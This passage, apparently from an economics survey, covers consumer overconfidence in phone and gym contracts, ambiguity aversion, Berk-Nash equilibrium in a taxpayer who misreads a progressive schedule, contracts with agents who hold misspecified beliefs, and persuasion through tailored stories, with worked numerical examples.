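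Under a monopoly, too narrow a prior can protect a customer. If she would benefit greatly from her phone in months of heavy demand but doesn't expect any such months, she undervalues the contract, and the monopolist has to lower its fee to persuade her to sign. Grubb proves that overconfidence never hurts a monopolist's customers if they do not overestimate their average demand and their benefit from calls rises at a constant or increasing rate as demand gets stronger.

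### Evidence from phone bills

Grubb tested the theory on 32,852 monthly bills from 2,332 student accounts, which a US university managed for a national phone company between 2002 and 2005. Students on the three most popular plans with an allowance stayed within it in 83% of months, using less than half of it on average. In the other 17%, they exceeded it by an average of 45%. Across all plans with an allowance, charges for extra minutes made up 23% of the company's revenue.

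In autumn 2002 the students could also choose a plan with a small fee and a constant price per minute. Of the 92 who instead chose the plan with the smallest allowance, 65% would have paid less by the minute, and those students would have saved an average of 42% of their plan's monthly fee. These figures exaggerate the students' errors, because even a well-chosen plan sometimes turns out badly. But if all 92 had paid by the minute, they would still have saved an average of 19% of the fee, which is harder to attribute to bad luck. Among the 124 students on the next plan up, the average saving was too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the students, 393, chose to pay by the minute, and only 5% of them would have done better with an allowance.

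The students who overpaid on the smallest plan used too few minutes to justify it on 56% of their bills and too many on 16%. They lost money in both kinds of month, but the heavy months were more expensive and accounted for more of the loss. Students who simply overestimated their use would have lost money mainly in light months, and students who underestimated it mainly in heavy ones.

The students' bills contradict another possible explanation for the menu, in which customers have correct beliefs and a monopolist offers three-part tariffs to separate those with steady use from those with variable use. Under that explanation, students on the larger plans would have more very light months than those on the smallest plan. Instead, students on the smallest plan used less than its allowance 79% of the time, while those on the next plan used less than that amount only 60% of the time.

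### Members who rarely visit the gym

A gym membership with no charge per visit is the opposite bet, which the member wins by going often. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, followed 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Among the 866 who took a monthly contract without a subsidy from an employer, the average member paid about $75 a month over the first six months and went 4.4 times a month. That comes to $17.27 a visit, compared with $10 on a ten-visit pass. Eighty percent would have saved money with passes. Over a whole membership, the average monthly member spent $1,423 and could have saved $614 of it by using passes.

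DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that gym members overestimate both how often they will go and how promptly they will cancel. They asked 48 gym users in a California shopping mall how often they expected to go the next month. The users expected 9.5 visits on average, more than twice the 4.17 in the club records, though the records covered different people. Monthly members also waited an average of more than two months between their last visit and the end of their contract, which cost them $187.

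Other explanations fit part of the evidence. Someone who knows she is lazy might buy a membership so that each visit is free and she goes more often. Part of the $614 would then be money she chose to spend on motivation, not a loss. But she would also know that she puts off paperwork, and DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that she would still cancel within days or weeks. Pressure from sales staff could explain both the choice of contract and the late cancellations, but not the optimistic forecasts. It also can't easily explain why 1,566 members took monthly contracts and paid $10.31 a visit after their health insurer had told them they could pay $6. Grubb accepts that members overestimate themselves, but points out that one can't tell from the records whether they are too optimistic about their self-control or about remembering to cancel.

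### Experience, alerts and regulation

Customers corrected some of these errors with experience, but slowly. Among students on the smallest phone plan, paying per minute would have saved money for 75% of those who left within six months and 58% of those who stayed longer. Monthly gym members paid even more per visit in their second six months, $22.56, because they went less often and did not cancel. Annual contracts expired unless the member renewed. The 35 unsubsidised annual members whom DellaVigna and Malmendier could follow into a second year went six times a month and paid $11.32 a visit. Having to make a new decision seems to have helped more than experience alone.

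*Choosing the Wrong Calling Plan* draws a more favourable conclusion about customers from a 1986 experiment with local telephone tariffs in Kentucky. Customers learned about their use and switched plans to lower their bills, even when the savings were very small.

Under pressure from the US Federal Communications Commission, phone companies began to alert customers who went over their allowance. An alert lets a customer stop making calls that are worth less to her than the higher charge. Grubb and Osborne (2015), in *Cellular Service Demand*, used phone bills from 2002 to 2004 to estimate what alerts would have done. They found that overconfidence cost customers $76 a year, and that customers did not keep track of their past use, so alerts would have told them something new. But they predicted that the companies would have responded by raising fixed fees and including fewer minutes, which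 would have outweighed the savings on extra charges and left the average customer $33 a year worse off.

Jiang (2014) instead estimates that the rule helps customers on average, because heavy users gain a lot, although most customers lose. Jiang used nationally representative data from all carriers, while Grubb and Osborne had data on customers of only one. Both estimates depend on a model of how companies reset their prices. Alerts may do more good in other markets. A summary of Grubb's research by Boston College Libraries (2015) reports that low-balance alerts could help bank customers even after banks adjust their other fees. In *Firms write contracts to exploit consumer overconfidence*, Grubb names credit cards as a market where regulation may help substantially.

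### A customer with a set of priors

Suppose the customer in the invented example follows the maxmin rule. One of her priors is that she will use 300 minutes, and another is the true pattern of 100 or 500. The $25 plan costs $65 on average under the second prior, while paying 10 cents a minute costs $30 under both, so she refuses the plan and avoids the $35 loss. Caution doesn't help if her priors cover only 290 to 310 minutes. The highest bill she can then imagine is $29 on the plan and $31 by the minute, so she takes the plan and pays $65 on average.

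A Bayesian would also refuse the plan if she gave the true pattern a probability above one in eight. So caution changes the decision when a customer's best estimate is below one in eight but she considers a higher figure plausible. A cautious customer who thinks the probability could be anything from zero to 20% refuses, because she expects to pay $33 in the worst case. A Bayesian who settled on 10% would expect to pay $29 and accept.

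Automatic renewal matters more for a customer who follows Bewley's rule, which favours the status quo. If she now pays by the minute, she refuses the $25 plan. But if she already has that plan, she keeps it, because it would be cheaper if she did use 300 minutes. A free trial that turns into a paid contract could exploit her in the same way, whereas a maxmin customer would cancel if she remembered to.

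The same caution can lead the maxmin customer to overpay for a different offer. Suppose she knows that she will use either 100 or 500 minutes a month, but thinks the chance of a heavy month could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. At 10 cents a minute, her worst-case average bill is 0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $10 = $46, so she accepts an offer of unlimited calls for $45. If the true chance of a heavy month is 50%, paying by the minute would cost her $30 on average. Unless she values the extra calls she could make, she loses an average of $15 a month.

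| Customer | Offered the $25 plan | Average bill | Offered unlimited calls for $45 | Average bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with the correct prior | refuses | $30 | refuses | $30 |
| Bayesian, sure of 300 minutes | accepts | $65 | refuses | $30 |
| Maxmin, 290 to 310 minutes | accepts | $65 | refuses | $30 |
| Maxmin, 10% to 90% chance of a heavy month | refuses | $30 | accepts | $45 |

Whether caution leads an agent to refuse a bet or to overpay depends on what she would face without the deal. Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, studied an investor who divides her wealth between a safe asset and an uncertain one. They showed that if she maximises expected utility, she neither buys nor short-sells the uncertain asset (sells it without owning it and settles up later) at exactly one price, but if she is averse to ambiguity,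 she does neither over a whole range of prices. Their model lets the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to less than one, but the maxmin rule gives the same result.

Suppose a broker trades a ticket that pays the amount of a stranger's phone bill, either $10 or $50, and an investor thinks the chance of the larger bill is between 10% and 90%. The ticket's expected value is between $14 and $46, so she buys only below $14 and sells short only above $46. She does nothing at prices in between, so the broker can't profit from her there, no matter how well he knows the stranger's habits. The cautious phone customer has the same set of priors, but she already owes the uncertain bill, so she will pay up to $46 to get rid of it.

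*Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity* (2022) confirms that no trade occurs over a range of prices in a more flexible model, where the investor gives some weight to the best case as well as the worst. If she weighs the two equally, she behaves like an ordinary Bayesian.

Many real customers overpay for flat rates. In a study of internet customers in Germany, described in Grubb's 2009 paper, Lambrecht and Skiera found three causes: customers overestimated their use, disliked risk, and enjoyed the service less when each unit cost them money, as a passenger might while watching a taxi meter. Ambiguity aversion could produce the same choices. DellaVigna and Malmendier reject risk aversion as an explanation for gym contracts because people should be almost indifferent to risk over such small sums, and *Choosing the Wrong Calling Plan* rules it out for the Kentucky telephone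 customers. Neither rules out ambiguity aversion, because a maxmin customer considers only the worst case, however small the sum. For gyms, the forecast of 9.5 visits suggests overestimation, since the survey asked people how often they expected to go, not how often they might.

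## A taxpayer who learns from the wrong model of the tax schedule

The phone customers in the previous section could have found out how much they used their phones by reading their bills. But a taxpayer with a misspecified model of the tax schedule can apply Bayes's rule to every tax bill and still never discover her mistake. The bills may even match her model exactly.

### The hypothesis that fits least badly

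An agent whose hypotheses leave out the truth ends up believing the one with the least relative entropy from the data. For a hypothesis θ, this is

K(θ) = E[ ln( q(Y) / q_θ(Y) ) ],

where q is the true distribution of an observation Y, q_θ is its distribution under the hypothesis, and E is the average under the true distribution. Relative entropy is zero if the hypothesis describes the data exactly and positive otherwise.

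For the fair coin and the four hypotheses in the first section, relative entropy is 0.020 for a 0.6 chance of heads, 0.087 for 0.3, 0.144 for 0.25 and 0.511 for 0.9. Every toss multiplies the agent's odds between two hypotheses by their likelihood ratio, so over t tosses the odds in favour of the better one grow roughly as e^(t × g), where g is the gap between their relative entropies. If 1,000 tosses produce 500 heads, her odds on 0.6 against 0.3 rise by a factor of about 10²⁹, so her prior soon stops mattering. The statistician Robert Berk proved the general result in 1966, and Esponda and Pouzo give a modern version in which the probability of every worse hypothesis shrinks exponentially.

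Her beliefs may never settle if two hypotheses fit the data equally well. Suppose the coin is fair, but she considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as the probability of heads. Her log odds then follow a random walk with no drift, and she swings forever between near certainty of one and near certainty of the other. When she is nearly sure of 0.75, a bookmaker who has watched the same tosses can charge her almost 75 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and is worth 50 cents. When she is nearly sure of 0.25, he can sell her a ticket on tails at the same price.

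The hypothesis that fits best is also not always the best one to act on. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani (2025) describes an agent who can bet $1 on heads, bet $1 on tails or stay out. The true chance of heads is 0.6, but she considers only 0.9 and 0.4. She comes to believe 0.4 because it fits better, so she bets on tails and loses an average of 20 cents a round. If she had believed 0.9, which is further from the truth, she would have bet on heads and won an average of 20 cents a round.

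### Beliefs and actions that support each other

In these examples, the agent sees the same coin whatever she does. A taxpayer's bills depend on how much she earns, and how much she earns depends on what she believes about tax. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where such a process can come to rest. Writing K(θ, x) for the relative entropy of hypothesis θ when the agent takes action x, they call x a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief μ such that

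1. x maximises her expected payoff under μ, and
2. μ gives positive probability only to hypotheses that minimise K(θ, x).

In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the taxpayer acts optimally given her beliefs, and those beliefs are the ones that best fit the data her actions produce. A Nash equilibrium also requires her to act optimally given her beliefs, but the beliefs must be correct. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a Bayesian learner's behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

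One of their examples is a taxpayer who thinks that tax is a fixed share of income when the rate actually rises with income. Suppose the tax on an income of x is x²/2, and the effort of earning x costs her another x²/2. If she understood the schedule, she would maximise

x − x²/2 − x²/2 = x − x²,

which is greatest at x = 1/2. She would pay 0.125 in tax and be left with 0.25 after tax and effort.

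If she thinks instead that tax takes a fixed share θ of her income, she maximises x − θx − x²/2 by choosing x = 1 − θ. Her actual tax divided by her income is (x²/2)/x = x/2, so θ = x/2 fits her bills best. Substituting this into x = 1 − θ gives x = 1 − x/2, or x = 2/3. At that income, her tax and the cost of her effort are each 2/9, which leaves her with 2/3 − 4/9 = 2/9.

| | Understands the schedule | Thinks tax is a fixed share |
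|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Tax paid | 0.125 | 0.222 |
| Cost of effort | 0.125 | 0.222 |
| Net payoff | 0.25 | 0.222 |
| Share of income paid in tax | 25% | 33% |
| True tax on a little extra income | 50% | 67% |

Suppose she starts with the best income, 0.5, and adjusts it according to her latest tax bill. The first bill is 25% of her income, so she decides to earn more and raises her income to 0.75. The next is 37.5%, so she cuts back to 0.625, where the share is 31.25%. The adjustments get smaller until her income settles at two thirds, where every bill is a third of her income, as she expects. She still believes that the tax on additional income is 33%, but it is really 67%, and her bills don't show that rate.

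The taxpayer is still better off than if she did not work, so the government's gain is extraction rather than harm. The government collects 0.097 more from her than it would from someone who understood the schedule, while she loses 0.028. The difference comes from extra work that the tax would have discouraged if she had understood the schedule.

A slightly richer model would remove the loss, even if that model were also wrong. Esponda and Pouzo consider a taxpayer who believes that her tax is a fixed amount plus a fixed share of her income. If her income varies a little from year to year for reasons outside her control, the line that best fits her tax bills has the same slope as the true schedule at her usual income. She comes to believe that she faces a 50% rate with a fixed rebate, and she chooses the right income of 0.5. She is wrong about what she would pay at very different incomes,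 but this doesn't affect her choice.

### How real taxpayers simplify the schedule

Many people treat their average tax rate as the rate on additional income, which economists call ironing. In *Measuring “Schmeduling”*, Rees-Jones and Taubinsky (2020) paid 4,197 US taxpayers for accurate forecasts of the federal income tax on someone who resembled them but had a different income. People who iron apply their own average rate to other incomes, so they overestimate the tax on poorer people and underestimate the tax on richer people. The forecasts showed this pattern. Using a statistical model, Rees-Jones and Taubinsky estimated that 43% of people iron and that nobody applies the rate on their own last dollar to all incomes. One likely reason people iron is that American payslips show total earnings and total tax withheld, which makes the average rate easy to work out.

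Forecasts might not reflect what people do, so Rees-Jones and Taubinsky also ran an experiment in which 3,130 people chose whether to add money to a taxed or an untaxed account. They randomly assigned each person one of 54 tax schedules. An estimated 35% acted on their average rate and 9% on the correct one, while the rest did not respond to either. People could look up the rates on additional income at no cost, but only 46% did. Those with five tax brackets were no more likely to use their average rate than those with two, which suggests that people do this out of habit rather than as a deliberate response to complexity.

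In their model of the US tax system, ironing benefits society as much as a 2.3% increase in government revenue would, or about $32 billion in the year they studied. It also makes a progressive tax more attractive to a government than a flat one. Under a flat tax, the average rate and the rate on additional income are the same, so people who iron make no mistake and don't work more as a result.

### Tax schedules and contracts designed around the mistake

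The government in the example gains by accident, but it could also exploit the taxpayer's mistake deliberately. Suppose it knows that she irons and can set k in a tax of k times the square of income. It would collect k/(1 + 2k)² from someone who understood the schedule. This is greatest at k = 1/2, so the schedule in the example already raises as much as a tax of this form can from such a taxpayer. Someone who irons earns 1/(1 + k) and pays k/(1 + k)², which is greatest at k = 1. The government can therefore double its rates and collect 0.25 from her, twice the most it could collect from a taxpayer who understood. She is left with 0.125, whereas someone who understood the doubled schedule would earn less and be left with 0.167.

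The same mistake also limits how much the government can collect. Once her behavior settles, she acts as if she faced a flat tax at her average rate θ, so she earns 1 − θ and pays θ(1 − θ), which is at most 0.25 under any schedule. The government could collect almost 0.5 from a taxpayer who understands the schedule by charging a fixed fee to anyone with an income. She would earn 1, pay the fee and be left with almost nothing after accounting for her effort. Someone who irons would see the fee take half of her income and respond by cutting her income to 0.5. The fee would then take all of it, and she would stop working.

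An employer who designs a contract for a worker with misspecified beliefs can also lose from her mistake. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (Li and Oikonomou, 2024) studies an employer who pays for results because he can't observe effort, and who can't make the worker pay him. In a version of the paper's example with dollar amounts, effort costs the worker $60. With effort, she produces a result worth $100 in 86% of cases and one worth $200 once in 10,000. Without it, she produces the $100 result in 14% of cases and never the $200 one.

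If the worker knows all this, the employer pays only for the $200 result, which proves that she worked. A bonus of $600,000 is worth $60 to her on average, just enough to cover her effort, and he keeps about $26. If she instead believes that the $200 result is just as likely when she does nothing, the bonus gives her no reason to work, and he has to pay for $100 results. Effort raises the chance of a $100 result by 72 percentage points, so he must offer $83.33 for each one. That costs him almost $72 on average, leaving him about $14 and her nearly $12 beyond the cost of her effort.

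The worker's belief is wrong by one chance in 10,000, and this reduces the employer's profit by a factor of 1.81. The mistake helps her, and she will never correct it by working, because it concerns what happens when she stops. But an employer who could not pay a $600,000 bonus would lose less from her mistake.

The worker's mistake favours her employer if she overestimates the probability of an outcome that he can tie her pay to. Suppose a job costs her $60 of effort and leads to outcome A 25% of the time and outcome B otherwise, but she thinks the two are equally likely. If he promises her $120 for A and nothing for B, she expects to break even and accepts. On average, he pays her $30, half the wage he would otherwise have to pay, and she loses $30 after counting her effort.

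Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, find the same combination of larger promises and smaller payments in simulations. They are interested in tasks that people delegate to AI systems, which may have an inaccurate model of their environment. The principal, who delegates the work, knows the true probabilities of how each action will change the situation, while the agent relies on a different model. At each of three steps, the principal considers the contracts that would make his preferred action look best to the agent and chooses the one that costs him least under the true probabilities. On average across 20 randomly generated problems, he earns more than he would if the agent shared his model, and she earns less, although she expects more.

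The principal has two advantages in those simulations. He knows the agent's model, and she never revises it, even when payments keep falling short of what she expects. When Yılmaz and colleagues make him infer the model from her choices, small errors in his estimate can reduce his payoff considerably. He can identify her model among about 300 candidates over 200 rounds if each round has three steps. With one step per round, he sometimes settles on the wrong model, because several models would lead her to make the same choices.

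In other cases the principal is mistaken. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) examines an employer and a labour market that hold wrong beliefs about a worker's innate ability while they learn how productive her effort is. If they underrate her ability, for example, they may credit too much of her good results to effort. The worker can then face distorted incentives even though her own beliefs are correct. The paper links this confusion between ability and effort to research on discrimination.

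### When experience exposes a wrong model

No evidence can make a Bayesian abandon a misspecified model, but evidence can keep her from settling on one action. Whether she settles depends on whether the data each action produces support taking that action again.

Unlike the taxpayer, the firm in another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples never settles on one price. It can charge $2 or $10, and it believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but it considers only a limited range of slopes and intercepts. On average it sells 34 units at $2 and 2 units at $10, a steeper fall than any it considers. After a long time at $2, its best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 units at $10, so it expects raising the price to increase its revenue from $68 to $100. When it tries $10, it takes in only $20 on average. After enough periods at that price it goes back to $2, and its old prediction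 gradually returns. The only long-run frequency of charging $10 that is consistent with its beliefs is one period in 36.

Some actions generate evidence that misleads the agent further. An instructor who criticises poor performances and praises good ones will see the criticised students improve and the praised ones get worse, even if every performance is pure luck, because unusually good or bad luck is usually followed by more ordinary luck. In Esponda and Pouzo's model, an instructor who doesn't allow for this concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, and eventually criticises even some above-average performances.

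Li and Oikonomou show that if an agent has only two actions, the share of time she spends on each almost always converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. With three or more actions it may not, and computing even an approximate equilibrium can take impractically long if a conjecture in complexity theory holds. An employer may therefore be unable to predict how a worker with a misspecified model will respond to a contract in the long run. They also report a result of Drew Fudenberg, Giacomo Lanzani and Philipp Strack that behaviour can settle only at "uniform" Berk-Nash equilibria, in which the action is best under every hypothesis that ties for the best fit. The taxpayer's income of two thirds meets this condition, because only one tax rate fits her bills best.

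The taxpayer would give up the fixed-share model only if she considered an alternative and had bills that distinguished between the two. If her income were sometimes 0.5 and sometimes 0.83, tax would take 25% in the first case and 42% in the second. A taxpayer who had thought of a rate that rises with income would quickly prefer that explanation, while one who hadn't would treat the differences as random and average them. If income were always two thirds, neither would have a reason to change her mind. It doesn't matter here where the wrong model came from, though it could have come from a persuader, as in the next section.

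### An agent who fears that all her hypotheses are wrong

A set of priors protects the taxpayer only partly if every prior assumes a fixed share. Suppose she follows the maxmin rule and always allows for a rate 10 percentage points above the share she observes. Her income then settles at 0.6, the solution to x = 1 − (x/2 + 0.1), and her net payoff is 0.24. A margin of 25 points would bring her income to the optimum of 0.5. But if each prior spreads its probability over many rates, they will all move towards the share she observes as she updates on her bills, and her income will drift back to two thirds. Caution helps her only because she was earning too much. If the rate fell with income, ironing would make her earn too little, and caution would reduce her income further.

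Lanzani studies an agent who suspects that the truth lies outside all of her hypotheses. She updates her probabilities for the hypotheses by Bayes's rule, but she values an action a at

Σ μ(q) × min over p of { E_p[u(a)] + R(p, q)/λ },

where μ(q) is her probability for hypothesis q, u is her utility and R(p, q) is the relative entropy of q from data drawn from p. As in the rule of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues from the first section, she looks for the worst distribution p, with a penalty for its distance from her hypothesis. The number λ measures her concern. When it is close to zero, the penalty is prohibitive and she maximises expected utility. When it is very large, she considers only the worst case.

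Her concern, λ, depends on how well her hypotheses have explained the past. It is the log-likelihood ratio between the best explanation from a much wider class and her best hypothesis, divided by the number of observations and by a constant c, which represents her tolerance for misfit. Over time, λ approaches the relative entropy of her best hypothesis divided by c.

In the betting example, the true chance of heads is 0.6, and the relative entropy for her hypothesis of 0.4 is 0.081. If c is below 0.2, λ is large enough to make her refuse the bet on tails, so she breaks even instead of losing 20 cents a round. She does not discover the profitable bet on heads, because she still considers 0.4 the best of her hypotheses. If the true chance were 0.4, her concern would fade, and she would bet on tails and win 20 cents a round.

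The long-run outcome depends on how strictly she judges misfit. If she attributes too much of it to chance, her concern disappears, and any action she settles on is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, as for an ordinary Bayesian. If she is too strict, even a tiny misfit eventually makes her follow the maxmin rule over every distribution that her hypotheses do not strictly rule out. Under Lanzani's rule, her concern settles between these extremes, at a level proportional to the misfit.

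Lanzani recommends that rule because it can meet two requirements at once. With a suitable c, the agent earns on average almost as much as her safest option guarantees, whatever the truth is. She also does almost as well as possible when one of her hypotheses is nearly right. In some decision problems, no consistently more lenient or more demanding rule meets both requirements. The right value of c depends on the problem. The proof assumes that the same hypothesis fits best whatever the agent does.

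If her model explains the data from some actions less well than others, her behaviour may cycle. In Lanzani's example, a central bank chooses between a conservative and an aggressive monetary policy, and does not realise that the aggressive one makes inflation more variable. While it follows the conservative policy, its model explains inflation well, so its concern that the model is wrong falls and it switches to the aggressive policy. Inflation then becomes harder to explain, so its concern rises and it switches back. If its tolerance c is low enough, it never settles on either policy, though it may still spend a stable share of its time on each.

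This kind of caution would protect the worker who was promised $120 for outcome A. She expects A half the time but sees it only a quarter of the time, so her model fits badly and her concern stays positive. She was only just willing to accept the contract, so any concern about an uncertain payment would make her refuse. The employer would have to offer something better, such as a guaranteed $60 wage.

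Concern about misfit can also make a mistake worse. Suppose a seller's goods are worth between 0 and 1 to him, with all values equally likely, and always worth 0.5 more to a buyer. The buyer makes an offer without knowing the value, and the seller accepts if the offer is at least what the goods are worth to him. Her best offer is 0.5, which gives her an average gain of 0.125. If she ignores that higher offers attract better goods, she settles on an offer of a third, and her average gain falls to 0.111. Lanzani shows that when buyers make this mistake, concern about misfit can discourage them further from trading, because not trading is the only option with a certain payoff.

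Lanzani's rule does not help the taxpayer in the original example. Tax takes exactly the share she expects, so relative entropy is zero, she has no concern, and she still earns two thirds. Lanzani proves that concern never raises her income above the Bayesian's and lowers it if her bills surprise her, but the surprise has to come from something other than her mistake about extra income.

In Lanzani's version of the example, the misfit comes from random variation in the tax rate. Suppose the taxpayer expects her rate to vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, but the actual figure is 5. Her bills are steadier than her model predicts, which counts as misfit, with a relative entropy of 0.318. If c is 0.01, the resulting concern lowers her income to 0.55 and raises her average net payoff to 0.247. If c is 0.002, she becomes so cautious that her income drops to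 0.32 and her payoff to 0.219, slightly lower than if she had no concern. If she is right about the variation, she has no concern at any value of c.

Rees-Jones and Taubinsky found that 35% of people acted on their average rate, fewer than the 43% who used it in forecasts. Lanzani sees this as support for the theory, which would predict such a gap if some people distrust their own model of the schedule. But the two figures come from different people doing different tasks, and more than half of those in the second study did not respond to tax rates at all.

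## An adviser who supplies the interpretation of the data

The taxpayer in the previous section arrived at a wrong model without help, but an adviser can also supply one on purpose. He only has to offer an explanation of the facts that leads the agent, by Bayes's rule, to the conclusion he wants. He can do this without hiding or inventing any data, even if the agent knows every fact he knows.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 2021, study an agent who has a firm prior but is open to suggestion about how to read the evidence. The adviser offers her a story, which specifies how probable each possible observation is in each state of the world. She compares it with any other stories she knows, including her own default one, and adopts whichever makes the data she has seen most probable. The measure she uses is the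 story's fit,

fit = Σ P(data | state) × prior(state), summing over the states,

where the story supplies P(data | state). She then updates her prior with the story she has adopted.

In one of their examples, an investor is considering a managed fund. She correctly believes that 20% of such funds are good and the rest are bad. Suppose a share costs $100 and is worth $200 if the fund is good and nothing if it is bad, so she buys if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be good. The fund had high returns last year, as 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones do. The fit of this true account, which is the probability it gives to high returns, is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 35%. Her posterior that the fund is good is 0.15/0.35, or 43%, so she doesn't buy without an adviser's influence.

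A broker who earns a commission might tell her that only good funds have high returns. If she believed him, she would be certain that the fund was good. But only 20% of funds would have high returns under his story, compared with 35% under hers, so his fits worse and she rejects it. He does better by saying that all good funds have high returns and that 18.75% of bad ones do too. This story's fit is 35%, the same as hers, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that she resolves ties in his favour. Her posterior rises to 0.2/0.35, or 57%, and she pays $100 for a share worth $86 on average.

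The broker has harmed an investor who had a correct prior, saw true data and even heard the true account of that data. The prosecutor who designed an investigation could not harm a judge with a correct prior, because the judge knew what the evidence meant.

### Fit and movement

The broker's limit follows from Bayes's rule, in which the fit is the denominator. Since P(data | state) can't exceed one,

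posterior(state) ≤ prior(state) / fit.

A story that fits well therefore can't move her beliefs far, because she learns little from data that she should have expected anyway. The adviser's story has to fit at least as well as her default one. If he knows her prior and her default story, he can find the highest probability he can induce by dividing her prior by the fit of her default story. For the investor, this is 0.2/0.35, or 57%, which is what he achieves. If she thought that only 10% of funds were good, the fit of her default story would be 30% and the highest probability would be 33%, so no story could persuade her to buy the fund.

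The broker can shift her beliefs further when the data are surprising. Suppose the fund had very high returns, which only 15% of good funds and 5% of bad ones achieve. By her own account, the chance that the fund is good is still 43%, but the fit of that account is only 7%. The broker can now say that good funds always have very high returns and bad ones never do. His story has a fit of 20%, so she adopts it and becomes certain that the fund is good.

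An adviser with several clients may need to speak to each one privately. Suppose a second client thinks that 40% of funds are good and that 64% of all funds have high returns. To persuade her to buy, the broker has to say that at least 40% of bad funds have high returns. The first client would believe this too, but her posterior that the fund is good would then be only 38%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that no single public story persuades both clients to buy, although the broker could persuade either one alone.

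### Why the truth can lose

In another of their examples, an entrepreneur's first two start-ups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor initially considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. In truth, one rate applies to all five start-ups, which implies a 57% chance that the next will succeed. A promoter claims that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three results count, which raises the forecast to 80%. The investor adopts this false account because it makes the exact record more likely, with a probability of 1 in 12 compared with 1 in 60 under the true account. If she were willing to consider any story at all, the promoter could raise her forecast to 99%.

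The adviser succeeds because he chooses his story after seeing the record, and the investor doesn't allow for this. His advantage is greater when the data are noisier. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a fund manager beats the market each year. Every possible ten-year record then has a probability of 1 in 1,024. If an investor thinks that one manager in 1,000 is a genius, an adviser could convince her that any manager is a genius by saying that geniuses always produce exactly his record and nobody else ever does. After only two years, each record has a probability of 1 in 4, and the adviser could raise her probability from 0.1% to no more than 0.4%. More data therefore help the adviser if the investor is open to false interpretations, although they would help her if she accepted only the true one.

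Few investors would listen to a story that contrived, but less contrived ones sell well. For the management book *Good to Great* (2001), Jim Collins picked 11 companies that had outperformed the stock market for 15 years and looked for what had changed at the start of that period. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that the companies' returns over 30 years were eight times more probable if their average return had changed at that point than if it had stayed the same. But the companies then did slightly worse than the market for nearly 20 years. With those years included, the story of a change fits 25% worse than the story of no change.

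Competition between advisers does not reliably bring out the truth. If one adviser wants the investor to be optimistic and another wants her to be pessimistic, each can defeat the other with a story that fits the record better and changes her beliefs less. The competition ends with a story under which the record was inevitable, which fits perfectly and leaves her prior unchanged. Likewise, a jury that hears equally skilled lawyers explain the same ambiguous evidence would reach the verdict it would have reached without that evidence.

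An honest adviser is at a disadvantage if she tells only the true story. In the start-up example, one false story leads to the correct forecast of 57% and fits the data 29 times better than the true story does. If she told that one, the promoter could get the forecast up to at most 76%, instead of 99%.

The broker can mislead the investor more when she averages the stories she hears than when she picks the one that fits best. Suppose she considers the true account of the fund and the broker's account equally likely at first, and weights each by its fit. The broker can then return to the story she rejected before, that only good funds have high returns. Her weighted average puts the chance that the fund is good at 64%, compared with the 57% he could achieve when she picked the best-fitting story. To protect herself, she would also have to allow for his having made up his story after seeing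 the returns.

### A story for every outcome

An adviser can also supply his stories before anyone knows the outcome. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina (2024) studies a sender who offers several stories at once, so that the agent will adopt a different one for each outcome. The agent's posteriors then no longer have to average to her prior.

Take the judge whose correct prior of guilt is 30% and who convicts if the probability reaches 50%. A forensic test will come out positive or negative, and suppose she has no idea how it works. The prosecutor tells her about two possibilities:

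- Every guilty defendant tests positive, and so do 3/7 of innocent ones.
- Every guilty defendant tests negative, and so do 3/7 of innocent ones.

If the test is positive, the story in which guilty defendants test positive has a fit of 60%, and the other has a fit of 40%. She adopts the story with the better fit and puts the probability of guilt at 50%. If the test is negative, the fits are reversed and she again arrives at 50%. She therefore convicts every defendant, and 30% of her verdicts are correct, compared with 70% if she acquitted everyone. If he designed the investigation instead of supplying the stories, he could get convictions in only 60% of cases.

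Aina works out exactly which combinations of posteriors a sender can produce this way. Each outcome has a best possible fit among the stories that would lead to the posterior the sender wants for that outcome. The sender can produce the combination if and only if these best fits add up to at least one. The condition is necessary because the probabilities that any single story gives the outcomes add up to one. If the best fits added up to less, every story would fit some outcome better than the story meant for that outcome.

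To raise the probability of guilt from p to r, the best possible fit is p/r. With n possible outcomes, the sender can therefore induce the same posterior r after every one of them if n × p/r is at least one, or

r ≤ n × p.

If a judge's prior probability of guilt is 30% and the data have two possible outcomes, the adviser can make her 60% sure of guilt whichever outcome occurs. With four possible outcomes, he can make her certain. When there are n possible outcomes and every state has a prior probability of at least 1/n, he can make her believe anything about the states after any outcome. This includes the case of an agent who considers two states equally likely and expects one of two outcomes.

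A true account of the test protects the judge only if it fits well. Suppose she knows that 75% of guilty defendants and 30% of innocent ones test positive. On her own, she would be right 72% of the time. But this account has a fit of only 44% after a positive result and 57% after a negative one, so the prosecutor's two stories still fit better and she convicts everyone. If instead 90% of guilty defendants and 10% of innocent ones test positive, the true account has a fit of 66% after a negative result. No story can raise the probability of guilt above 45% in that case, so she acquits, and she is right 90% of the time overall.

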